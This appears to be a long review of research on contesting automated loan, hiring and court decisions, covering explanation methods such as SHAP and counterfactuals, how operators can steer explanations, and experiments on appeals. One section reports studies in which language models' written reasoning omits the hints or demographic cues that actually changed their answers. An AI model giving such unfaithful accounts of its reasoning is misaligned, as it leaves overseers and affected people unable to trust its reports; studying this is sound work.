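An anchor is a short list of conditions under which the model's decision hardly ever changes for nearby records. If 98% of the sampled records that meet the conditions get the same decision as the applicant, the anchor's precision is 0.98 and the remainder, δ, is 0.02. Anchors can be compared with reason rules, which hold that certain facts are sufficient for a decision. In the German data, a small decision tree refused all 83 training records with certain kinds of current account and loans longer than 31.5 months. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this anchor with a rule that applicants in certain savings categories should get loans of that length, and ten training records fell under both. By Theorem 3, if the rule is correct and the share of nearby records that fall under both is greater than δ, some nearby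 decision is wrong. This is because the rule requires approval for every record in the overlap, but the anchor's precision means that too few were approved.

This result makes the reason rule look weaker than it is. If the rule is correct and covers the applicant, the bank's refusal is wrong by the bank's own standard, and she can prove that from the rule alone, without an anchor. The paper's counterexample avoids this case by using a person at 0.55 and a rule that covers only people below 0.5. An anchor may still help to show which factors decided the model's output. Rules without exceptions are hard to find in lending, where an applicant with a high salary may also have heavy debts.

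### Evidence about the person herself

Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence that would reach the upper levels. One kind comes from predictive multiplicity. If a developer repeats the training process 100 times, varying the choices that nobody could defend as uniquely right, such as the random starting values, the result might be 100 models of about the same accuracy. Researchers call this collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many researchers would include any model of similar accuracy, but Freiesleben and colleagues require the models to come from the same process, so that they also share the developer's background assumptions.

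Let 62 of the models refuse the applicant and 38 approve her. If refusal is the decision her features warrant, 38 models are wrong about her. If approval is, 62 are wrong. Either way, a model that the process turns out at random is wrong about her with a probability of at least about 0.38. This is Theorem 4:

P(error) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

The figure is approximate because 100 models are only a sample, and the standard error here is about 0.05.

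The bound describes the process, so it doesn't mean that this refusal has a 38% chance of being wrong. If her features do warrant refusal, the 38 models that would have approved her are mistaken, and the bank happened to use one of the others. If all 100 models refuse her, the bound is zero, but the refusal could still be wrong, because the models all learned from the same records and may share a mistake. The theorem assumes that her recorded features are true and that the bank has no good reason to think its own model better than the rest.

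A split can arise in two ways. The 100 estimates might all lie between 0.44 and 0.53, close together but on both sides of the threshold. Or they might range from 0.2 to 0.8, in which case the developer's method has learned very little about people like her. Her complaint seems much stronger in the second case, but both could produce 62 refusals, so a reviewer should ask for the estimates as well as the count. Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversing a decision. On its own, it seems more like a good reason for somebody to examine the file, because a bank that reversed every split decision would also approve people whom its own standard would refuse.

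Wrong input values lead to a firmer result. Theorem 5 assumes that the model decides correctly whenever its inputs are true. If the applicant proves that an input was false, and the model decides differently on the true one, the original decision was wrong. The woman whose debt-to-income ratio the bank recorded as 47% instead of 37% can now finish her case. Suppose that, with the rest of her file constant, each point off the ratio adds 0.006 to the estimate:

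- at 47%, the recorded figure, the estimate is 0.46, and the bank refuses
- at 40%, it is 0.46 + 7 × 0.006 = 0.502, just over the threshold
- at 37%, the true figure, it is 0.46 + 10 × 0.006 = 0.52, and the bank approves

If each point were worth only 0.003, the estimate at 37% would be 0.49, and the refusal would stand even though the record would be just as false. She cannot tell from her payslips which case applies. With a LIME weight of −0.006, she could guess by assuming that the slope stays the same for ten points, whereas a what-if query returns the model's actual output.

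The bank cannot object to the assumption that the model is correct without questioning the model it relies on. Correcting her ratio from 47% to 37% also affects the count of models. The split of 62 to 38 was calculated at 47%, so the developer would have to enter 37% in all 100 models before the bound applied to her.

The remaining kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the system did not use. For example, the applicant might have signed a contract for a better-paid job, but the form has no field for it. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who answers a school's accusation of cheating with drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947. Under this principle, people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Theorem 6 supports the principle by showing that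 an ideal predictor that uses additional facts makes, on average, no more mistakes than an ideal predictor without them.

If we count mistakes, this holds only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose a cautious lender uses 0.8, and a hundred applicants each have a warranted probability of repayment of 0.82. The lender approves them all, and 18 default. New facts then show that fifty of them are at 0.90 and fifty at 0.74. The lender now refuses the second fifty, 37 of whom would have repaid, and 5 of the first fifty default, so the mistakes rise from 18 to 42. The lender may still be better off. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, and if a lost customer costs one unit, the total cost falls from 72 to 57. More evidence serves the lender's aims, but it can leave more creditworthy people without a loan.

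The theorem also assumes that the lender has the new facts about everyone, whereas real applicants volunteer only the facts that help them. The bank will usually have no model that includes the new job, so the applicant has to persuade a person, who must judge how much it matters. Even the best evidence may not settle whether she would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant who would later win the lottery and repay in full, even though all the evidence points to default.

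### Discrimination, unusual people and faulty data

Huang and Grote start with three ways in which decisions go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would expose each of them. Counterfactuals work best for discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough for a rejected applicant to demand that the employer revoke the decision. The counterfactual need not describe the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. They imagine a candidate, Kenji, who would have got the job if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. The employer's software might report only the year of experience, but Kenji should be free to rely on the counterfactual about race.

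Behm's case was harder. It depended on whether a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to connect his result to his illness and show that the illness was irrelevant to the work. The same counterfactual would be less useful to an applicant with the same score whose illness had affected previous jobs.

Ruling out discrimination takes far more statements than finding one instance of it. A model might treat a Black man and a white woman exactly as it treats a Black woman, and still favour white men. Changing only the Black woman's race or only her sex would then leave the decision the same, but changing both would alter it. An investigator therefore needs a statement for every combination of changes. With *k* yes-or-no attributes, that means 2ᵏ − 1 statements, or 7 for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. The number is higher when attributes have more than two values,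 so three attributes with four possible values each require 63.

Huang and Grote treat this growth as a problem of how much computation is needed. But a computer could run 1,023 variants of one application very quickly, so the greater difficulty is probably deciding what to vary. If race is not one of the model's inputs, a test cannot vary it, even though a postcode may carry much of the same information. A test that changes one input and holds the rest constant may therefore find no dependence on race in a system that disadvantages one racial group.

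Huang and Grote illustrate poor fit to an unusual person with Yaojun, an invented vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that his rating would have been lower if he were not vegan. The link is sensible in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The model may be right about 95% of patients, but he has a reason to think he is in the other 5%. Freiesleben and colleagues would call his diagnosis overlooked evidence. The counterfactual helps by showing him that his diet raised his rating, but he has to know a good deal about diet, anaemia and his own condition to see that his diagnosis is relevant.

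Thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, so the rating in this example may be correct even though the reason behind it fails. Huang and Grote do not mention this difficulty. Discrediting the stated reason for a decision does not show that the decision is wrong, and an operator could say so in reply.

For faulty data, where Huang and Grote find counterfactuals inefficient, both papers recommend showing people their records.

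### Starting a review and winning one

Huang and Grote conclude that the right counterfactual can give someone a basis for a challenge, while Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals do not justify overturning a decision. Both can be true because they use different standards. Huang and Grote use the triggering standard, which requires evidence of a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues use the overturn standard, which requires evidence that would oblige the bank to reverse its decision. The German applicant whom the model would have approved for a slightly larger loan should meet the triggering standard, since any sensible loan officer would want to know what had happened. That evidence does not meet the overturn standard, because the model's mistake might be approving the larger loan rather than rejecting the smaller one.

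Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination as a reason to contest a decision and ask only whether the bank's beliefs about a person are sound. A model could estimate an applicant's chance of repayment perfectly and still use her race to do it. A counterfactual that revealed this might justify reversing the decision on ethical or legal grounds, whatever the theorems imply about accuracy.

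If most models are wrong somewhere, though, a low triggering standard would force operators to review almost every refusal, because a determined applicant with enough explanations could probably find a conflict near her own record. Huang and Grote are still pessimistic, because the operator usually chooses which counterfactual to send and the recipient may not recognise a useful one. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker's help.

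### How far the proofs reach

The theorems assume that the applicant's intuitions are correct. Even then, an intuition proves only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case, and a mistaken intuition proves nothing. Continuity, the intuition that similar people should get similar decisions, cannot be correct everywhere. Any lender that uses a threshold must treat some very similar people differently, and a perfect model at the constructed lender would refuse at 0.49 and approve at 0.51. There can also be good reasons for a sudden change, as when one applicant is 17 and the other 18. An applicant with an estimate of 0.46 should therefore expect to find approved neighbours, and finding one is only weak evidence of an error.

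In Theorem 1, the applicant lacks proof that the neighbour deserved approval. If the bank's repayment records showed that people like the neighbour do repay, continuity would imply that refusing the applicant was wrong. A counterfactual can therefore be part of a winning case if someone supplies that evidence. However, the bank holds the records, and since the neighbour is usually hypothetical, it loses nothing by calling the neighbour's approval a mistake.

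The framework also relies on the operator to honour its own standards once someone shows that it has broken them. Freiesleben and colleagues defend this by arguing that most disputes are settled by negotiation rather than in court. They acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial but leave open who should then supply the evidence and who should mediate. This gap is serious because the remedies require the bank to pay for the 100 models, open its own model to queries and read the new employment contract, all for someone it has already rejected. The framework also does not help a person who thinks the threshold itself is unfair, since the bank's choice of threshold defines what counts as correct.

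The proofs cover only three methods. Freiesleben and colleagues believe that others, including techniques that examine a model's internal workings, would do no better, but have not proved it. Plainly stating the rule a system follows can sometimes do more than these methods. Vredenburgh cites an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers who learned this could see why the system had credited them with income in weeks when they earned nothing, and could use their payslips to prove the error.

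The difference between explanations and other evidence is also smaller than the paper's title suggests. "Had your ratio been 37%, we would have approved the loan" is a counterfactual explanation if the bank chooses to send it, and the result of a what-if query if the applicant asks for it. Either way, the same statement wins her case when combined with her payslips. But nothing would lead the bank's software to pick 37% over any other figure, whereas she can ask about 37% because she knows it is her true ratio.

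## Tests of whether explanations are accurate and stable

Freiesleben and colleagues assume in their theorems that the explanation is faithful. This is hard to check directly, because people use explanation software when they don't already know exactly why a complicated model refused an applicant. Researchers therefore test the software indirectly. They compare several methods on one decision, run the same method again, or change something that should not matter, such as how a record groups people's ages.

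Many of these tests concern SHAP, a feature attribution method based on game theory. SHAP adds a person's features to a comparison record one at a time and measures how much each one changes the model's output. It then averages those changes over every order in which the features could be added. For example, the bank's model scored the man who had moved house and changed jobs at 0.45, and would score someone who had done neither at 0.60. Adding the new job first lowers the score by 0.04, and adding it after the new address lowers it by 0.12, so SHAP attributes the average reduction, 0.08, to the new job. The result changes if the comparison is with someone else.

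| Comparison record | Score | Share of new job | Share of new address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job, same address | 0.60 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| New job, same address | 0.56 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Same job, new address | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. The bank could blame his job, his address or both without misreporting the model. In practice, SHAP averages over a sample of other people's records, known as the background, so its explanation depends on whose records are in the sample.

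### Whether methods agree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models for four datasets: defendants with COMPAS scores, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They measured agreement partly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs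 put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

The methods agreed more about which features belonged in the top five, but the COMPAS data have only seven features, so any two lists of five share at least three. LIME and SHAP did agree closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches of the image.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reinterprets these results. Many of the methods calculate different quantities, so they should be expected to disagree. Disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same settings, including what they substitute for a missing feature. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help an applicant much, because a bank that lists the "main reasons" for a refusal in a letter need not state which quantity it ranked.

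Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, varied the model and kept the explanation method fixed. The study made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of them, the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but models built from decision trees often disagreed with linear models, which add up a separate effect for each feature. A linear model cannot represent an extra penalty for moving house and changing jobs together, so it spreads that penalty over other features. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but an applicant who contests the main reason for her refusal may be contesting an effect of the type of model the bank bought.

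Attributions are easiest to check when the model is linear. Anyone with the model can then calculate a feature's SHAP value by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's figure and the average. For example, if each percentage point of debt-to-income ratio lowers the estimate by 0.006 and the average ratio is 30%, a recorded ratio of 47% contributes 17 × −0.006, or −0.102.

### Running the explanation again

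Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times, each with a different random background of 100 records. With a neural network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature differed between two runs 42.9% of the time. On two much smaller datasets, one about German loans and one about diabetes, the usual leading feature came first in 96–97% of runs.

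The likely reason is that the order can easily change when several features have nearly equal influence. Suppose the background for the man who moved contains 80 people who neither moved nor changed jobs, 10 who only moved and 10 who only changed jobs. His new job then comes first, with a share of −0.076 against −0.067 for his address. If the next sample instead contains 5 who only moved and 15 who only changed jobs, his address comes first, at −0.0725 against −0.070, even though neither he nor the model has changed.

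Explanations could be unstable even for confident predictions, and stable ones were not necessarily accurate. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with a compressed summary of the data, the explanations varied much less between runs. On the large credit dataset, however, the top three features differed substantially from those calculated with the full data in 78–90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

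Generating one explanation for each of 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. That may be too slow for a bank that wants to rerun every explanation many times, but rerunning the explanation for one disputed refusal would take little time. The bank could do this and tell the applicant whether the ranking of factors stays the same. It could also use a larger background dataset, which earlier research found to improve stability.

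### Small changes to the record or the model

An explanation can also change when the person's record changes slightly. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola found in 2018 that LIME and SHAP could give noticeably different explanations for nearly identical inputs. The model itself can cause this, because if its outputs vary erratically for records similar to an applicant's, a faithful explanation has to vary too.

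Counterfactuals can fail when the developer retrains the model, because the search for a small change tends to stop just past the threshold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes counterfactuals this close to the threshold as particularly unstable. In the loan example, a ratio of 40% gave an estimate of 0.502. If a retrained model scored the applicant 0.003 lower, the bank would refuse her at 40%, even though she had done what the bank told her to do in its letter.

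Some methods are designed to produce counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested such methods on four datasets under eight kinds of change, and found that guarantees against small adjustments to a model's parameters are a poor guide to whether counterfactuals remain valid after retraining. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that if many applicants follow the same recommendation, they change the data on which the developer refits the model, and the new model may reject them.

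These failures matter mainly for recourse. Someone contesting a past refusal needs to know what the old model would have done, and a counterfactual that was true of that model remains true after the model is replaced. However, a reviewer can confirm the counterfactual only if the bank has kept the old model.

### Who chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer looking for bugs wants the most revealing explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that gives the applicant no grounds to contest the refusal. The bank can act on this preference because it chooses the explanation method and its settings, the model, and often the background data.

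These choices let the bank select from many possible explanations. On the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues used a common type of model and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. When they generated a varied set for a typical applicant, fewer than half also worked for a second type of model that had reached the same decision. On a breast cancer dataset, they found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. They conclude that such explanations have very limited use in adversarial settings but are still useful for debugging and scientific research.

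Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could deliberately build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations did not reveal the discrimination. More recent work suggests that manipulating explanations can take much less effort. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, left a model of people's incomes untouched and changed only how the explanation software represented age. For one person, grouping ages into 12 equal bands moved age from first to fifth in the ranking of important features. The team also merged racial categories in data on public health insurance. Putting White and Black people in one category reduced the apparent importance of race almost to zero. About 98% of the explanations still added up to the model's original decision, so an auditor who checked only that would have found little wrong.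 Analysts routinely group ages and merge small categories for ordinary reasons, so the grouping alone wouldn't show whether someone meant to mislead.

*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) names the general problem and compares it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one with a publishable result. An operator can similarly search through many true explanations and send the one that suits its purposes. The paper limits the term to counterfactual explanations, but it describes the SHAP results equally well. The operator doesn't have to lie, because a statement about asking for £2,000 less can be true without revealing an error in the file.

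These experiments used public datasets, so they show that explanations are easy to steer but not whether banks steer them. But an applicant who receives a single explanation cannot tell whether the bank chose it to protect itself or to help her, or just used the software's default settings. If an outside examiner can query the system, Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the operator's explanations and testing the system's decisions directly.

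### The reasons that language models give

An employer that screens applications with a large language model can ask the model for its reasons. Researchers test such reasons by changing one thing in the input and checking whether the answer changes and whether the model mentions the change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged two models towards wrong answers. In one test, the correct answer to every sample question was option A, and in another, the prompt suggested a wrong answer. The models often gave the answers they were nudged towards, and in the second test accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations gave plausible arguments for these answers, but only one of the 426 that the researchers reviewed mentioned the nudge.

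Later models that reason at length before answering did better, but their reasoning still usually omitted what had changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

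Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) had several models make hiring decisions from realistic job descriptions and CVs, varying the details that signalled an applicant's race and sex. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants, yet the models' written reasoning gave no sign of it. A rejected applicant who read that reasoning would find no grounds for a complaint. Rerunning her CV under another name might not help either, because a difference of this size may change the outcome for only a minority of applicants. Someone would have to test many CVs to detect the bias.

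Written reasoning is more dependable when a model cannot reach its answer without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that when a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it. Screening a CV probably requires little written reasoning. The 2025 finding may also overstate how dependable written reasoning is in newer models, which have less need to write their reasoning down.

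### A ranking against the EU's AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) compared how well ten explanation methods fit the duties in the EU's main law on AI. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, brevity and whether it misses real influences, then weighted each property by how strongly a given provision seems to require it. SHAP ranked first under every provision they considered. For the article about explaining individual decisions to the people affected, SHAP scored 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors at 0.68.

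The ratings are judgements based on published research, not new measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised every one. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

SHAP received 4 out of 5 for both stability and resistance to manipulation, ratings that seem generous given the experiments with random backgrounds and regrouped ages. Its overall score of 0.80 is the average of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. If both robustness ratings fell from 4 to 2, the robustness score would be 0.4 and the overall score 0.67, just behind Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings in the same way. The top marks for faithfulness also depend on using exact SHAP values, but many operators will use approximations.

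These tests measure only how well a method describes the model. Even a perfect description of why the model refused the applicant would rest on the false debt-to-income ratio.

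## Experiments on how explanations affect the people who receive them

A refused applicant who reads an explanation may notice the false entry in her file and appeal, or she may conclude that the bank treated her properly and decide not to appeal. Experimenters have mostly measured trust, perceived fairness and willingness to appeal, and have rarely tested whether readers can find a mistake.

### Explanations and the wish to appeal

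ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation.

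On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation. It fell to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, people leaned slightly towards appealing. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional confidence in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The release gives averages but not how widely the answers varied, so these effects are hard to compare in size with those in other experiments.

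A general explanation of how the AI works says nothing about the litigant's own case, so it can't show whether the ruling was right. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself, which lowered it by 0.93. Most of the drop therefore probably had little to do with people learning that their own case was weak. The researchers estimate that respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, so explanations seem to have raised trust in the process largely because the court had taken the trouble to give them.

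### What makes a refusal seem fair

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how much a reason has to contain to make a decision seem fairer. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who needed a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Each letter either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

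In the daycare case, one version of the letter gave no reason for the refusal. Another said only that the allocation followed "the applicable regulations". A third listed general criteria, such as the capacity of the chosen centres. The most specific versions added either the cause (those centres had no free places) or a counterfactual (the mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away). The table shows how many points each reason added to perceived fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason, across all three cases.

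| Reason in the letter | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| General criteria | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Criteria and the cause | +1.22 | +0.82 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual | +1.10 | +0.74 |

Specific reasons raised fairness ratings the most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. Without them, participants rated human decisions about half a point fairer than automated ones. With them, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. The phrase about regulations contained nothing the reader could check, but for automated decisions it still produced about a quarter of the improvement that specific reasons did. In the university case, when an official had made the decision, the phrase did about as well as specific reasons. An operator could therefore make its decisions seem somewhat fairer without disclosing anything.

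A right to contest may do more for perceived fairness than an explanation does. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. They varied three features of the process independently:

- whether the bank explained the refusal, with the weight of each factor and some counterfactuals
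- whether an employee checked the decisions about which the software was least confident
- whether Kim could do nothing, could object and send new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a different person for a fresh decision

Explanations made participants think that the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings left unexplained by the other features. The right to contest improved ratings of the procedure and accounted for 14% of the equivalent variation. The kind of contest the bank offered made no detectable difference. Ratings of the procedure also predicted ratings of overall fairness better than ratings of the information did. Each extra point for the procedure went with 0.87 more points overall, compared with 0.27 for each extra point for the information.

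Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that participants valued the right to contest more when Kim also had an explanation, as would be expected if they saw an explanation mainly as something to use in a challenge. The data were about thirteen times as likely if explanations and the right to contest did not interact as if they did. Human oversight made no detectable difference either. The data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one, but the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one.

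Even when Kim could contest the refusal, participants doubted that Kim had much say in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without a right to contest, −0.81 with a right to object and −0.65 with a right to a new decision-maker.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment about content moderation that compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. None of the appeals improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy people thought the decision was, or how much control they felt they had. The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants wrote appeals that could not change the outcome. In the study by Yurrita and colleagues, participants read that Kim could contest the refusal but never saw a contest fail. This may explain why the appeals experiment had a more discouraging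 result, since people may think less of appeals after losing one.

### When the outcome matters more than the explanation

Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant partly because people tend to judge a process by whether it gave them what they wanted. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) studied that tendency directly in *AI Resource Allocation*. They told each of 929 people in Germany that an AI system would divide work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places among that person and 40 others. Participants entered their preferences and waited while the system appeared to process them. Each person got their preferred option in two of the four cases.

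A third of the participants saw no explanation, and another third saw a short list of the factors the system had considered. The rest saw a technical account that described the algorithm and included a diagram of a neural network and a table of what the group had asked for. Esch and colleagues expected the short list to work best, especially after a disappointing outcome.

Getting the preferred option had by far the largest effect on perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system again. The amount of explanation had no overall effect on any of these, and it mattered no more to people who had lost out than to those who had not. Esch and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without the effect. They treated values of 0.2 or less as conclusive evidence against an effect, and the values for the overall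 effect of explanation were all about 0.003 or lower. These figures may overstate the certainty, because Bayes factors tend to favour "no effect" when researchers make very broad assumptions about the size of the effect, as default software settings often do.

The null result is hard to reconcile with the Dublin experiment, in which even a general explanation raised trust considerably. One possible reason is that a losing litigant may care more about an explanation than someone who misses out on a garden plot. Another is that Esch and colleagues told participants which factors the system weighed but not why they had lost, whereas the largest effects in the German letters came from reasons about the individual case. *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reported three earlier experiments in which the style of an explanation mattered mainly when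 people could compare several styles, which real applicants normally can't do because they get only one letter. People who repeatedly saw one style responded more to the situation than to the explanation.

Esch and colleagues also assigned the outcomes at random, so the system had not weighed anyone's experience or preferences, and the explanations that mentioned these factors were false. The researchers told participants this afterwards but did not test whether anyone had noticed. An experiment can therefore carefully measure how people react to explanations without showing whether they can recognise a false one.

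### Two ways to read a fall in appeals

In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), which asked people in several countries about automated decisions, one participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." But participants also said that an explanation might show someone that there was no reason to appeal. The fall in the Dublin experiment could mean that explanations spared people hopeless challenges, but it could also mean that people with good cases read something reassuring and gave up.

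In an invented example, a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 60% of applicants appeal, and the rate is the same for right and wrong refusals. The bank then starts sending explanations, and the overall appeal rate falls to 45%. The table shows the appeals before the change and three ways the same fall could happen.

| | Appeals against the 100 wrong refusals | Appeals against the 900 correct refusals | All appeals | Share that are justified |
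|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 | 10% |
| Explanations deter everyone equally | 45 | 405 | 450 | 10% |
| Explanations deter only people with correct refusals | 60 | 390 | 450 | 13% |
| Explanations also reveal errors | 80 | 370 | 450 | 18% |

If explanations deter everyone equally, 135 people avoid a pointless appeal, but 15 people with justified challenges also give up. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the stakes, since a pointless appeal may take an afternoon but someone wrongly refused may lose a house. If explanations deter only people with correct refusals, the bank still avoids 150 reviews and nobody gives up a justified challenge. If explanations also help people find mistakes, 20 more wrongly refused applicants appeal.

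The bank would see 450 appeals in all three cases, but it could learn something from how many succeed if its reviewers recognise the justified ones. An experiment about an imagined ruling has no reviewers, so researchers have to decide in advance which rulings are wrong and compare how people respond to wrong and right ones. The press release about the Dublin experiment does not include such a comparison. The numbers in the example are also not estimates of what would happen in court, because a drop from 5.26 to 4.46 on a rating scale does not correspond to any particular drop in appeals.

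### An experiment with a planted error

Very few experiments seem to plant an error in a decision and then track whether the decision subject finds it, appeals and wins. Yurrita and colleagues, Henning and Langenbach, and Esch and colleagues all varied what people learned about a decision, but none of them compared correct decisions with incorrect ones. Researchers who study AI advice sometimes vary its accuracy, but their participants decide whether to rely on the advice, not whether to contest a refusal. The vignettes would also need a different design, because someone reading about Kim has no independent knowledge of Kim's income and so could not notice that the bank had it wrong.

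A better experiment would concern something that participants know about themselves. Each participant would complete 27 short tasks for pay, and software would then decide who gets a £10 bonus, based on the number of tasks completed and the person's speed. It would refuse everyone. For a random half, the refusal would be correct because the pass mark is high. The other half would have a lower pass mark and would have earned the bonus, except that the software records only 21 of their 27 tasks.

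Within each half, one group would get no explanation. A second group would be told how many tasks the software had counted, which would expose the error if there was one. A third would be told only that they would have got the bonus if they had worked faster, which could be true but would draw attention away from the error. People in a fourth group could ask the software their own questions, as Huang and Grote propose.

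Appealing should take a few minutes of unpaid effort, and a reviewer with access to the original task log should be able to award the bonus. The researchers would record who noticed the error, who appealed and on what ground, and who won. (They would also have to tell everyone the truth afterwards and pay the bonuses that people had earned.)

The crucial comparison is how much an explanation changes appeals among wrongly refused people and among correctly refused people. If it cuts appeals from 60% to 45% in both cases, it deters everyone equally. If it cuts appeals only among the correctly refused, it spares people hopeless challenges. A standard calculation suggests that about 340 people in each of four groups, or roughly 1,350 in total, would give an 80% chance of telling the two patterns apart. That is less than a third of the sample that Henning and Langenbach recruited. Adding the misleading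 explanation would require two more groups, bringing the total to about 2,000 people.

Recording each step separately would also show where challenges fail. If 80 of 100 wrongly refused people noticed the error but only 30 appealed, a clearer explanation would probably help less than an easier appeal form. If only 10 noticed and all 10 appealed, it would make sense to improve the explanation first.

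### From imagined appeals to real ones

Vignette experiments are good at isolating causes. Henning and Langenbach assigned the letters at random and changed only a few sentences, so those sentences must account for the higher ratings, not differences between the readers. Researchers cannot easily do this with real refusals, because an organisation that writes better letters may also make better decisions.

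But the ratings are weak evidence of how many people would appeal. Rating a scenario takes a second, while a real appeal involves finding papers, meeting a deadline and perhaps annoying a lender or employer whose goodwill the person still needs. In Myers West's survey of social media users, 245 people had chosen not to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that some did not know how to and others expected no reply. Imagined scenarios also leave out the money and anger involved in real decisions, which could make people more persistent than the ratings suggest.

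A field experiment on the forum site Reddit shows how far effort alone can change behaviour. For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with the volunteer moderators of a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members. Over four months, 880 banned users asked the moderators to let them back in. Messages from 438 of them went straight to the moderators, as usual. The other 442 first had to fill in a form about what they had done, which rule they had broken and how they would behave in future.

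Only 131 of the 442 people finished the form, typically in about five minutes, although all 442 had already sent a message. The moderators lifted 42 bans in this group, or 32% of the appeals they read, compared with 48 in the other group, or 11%. People whose first message was abusive were much less likely to finish the form. Atreja and colleagues also trained a program on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from the first message whether an appeal would succeed. People with better predicted chances were more likely to persist.

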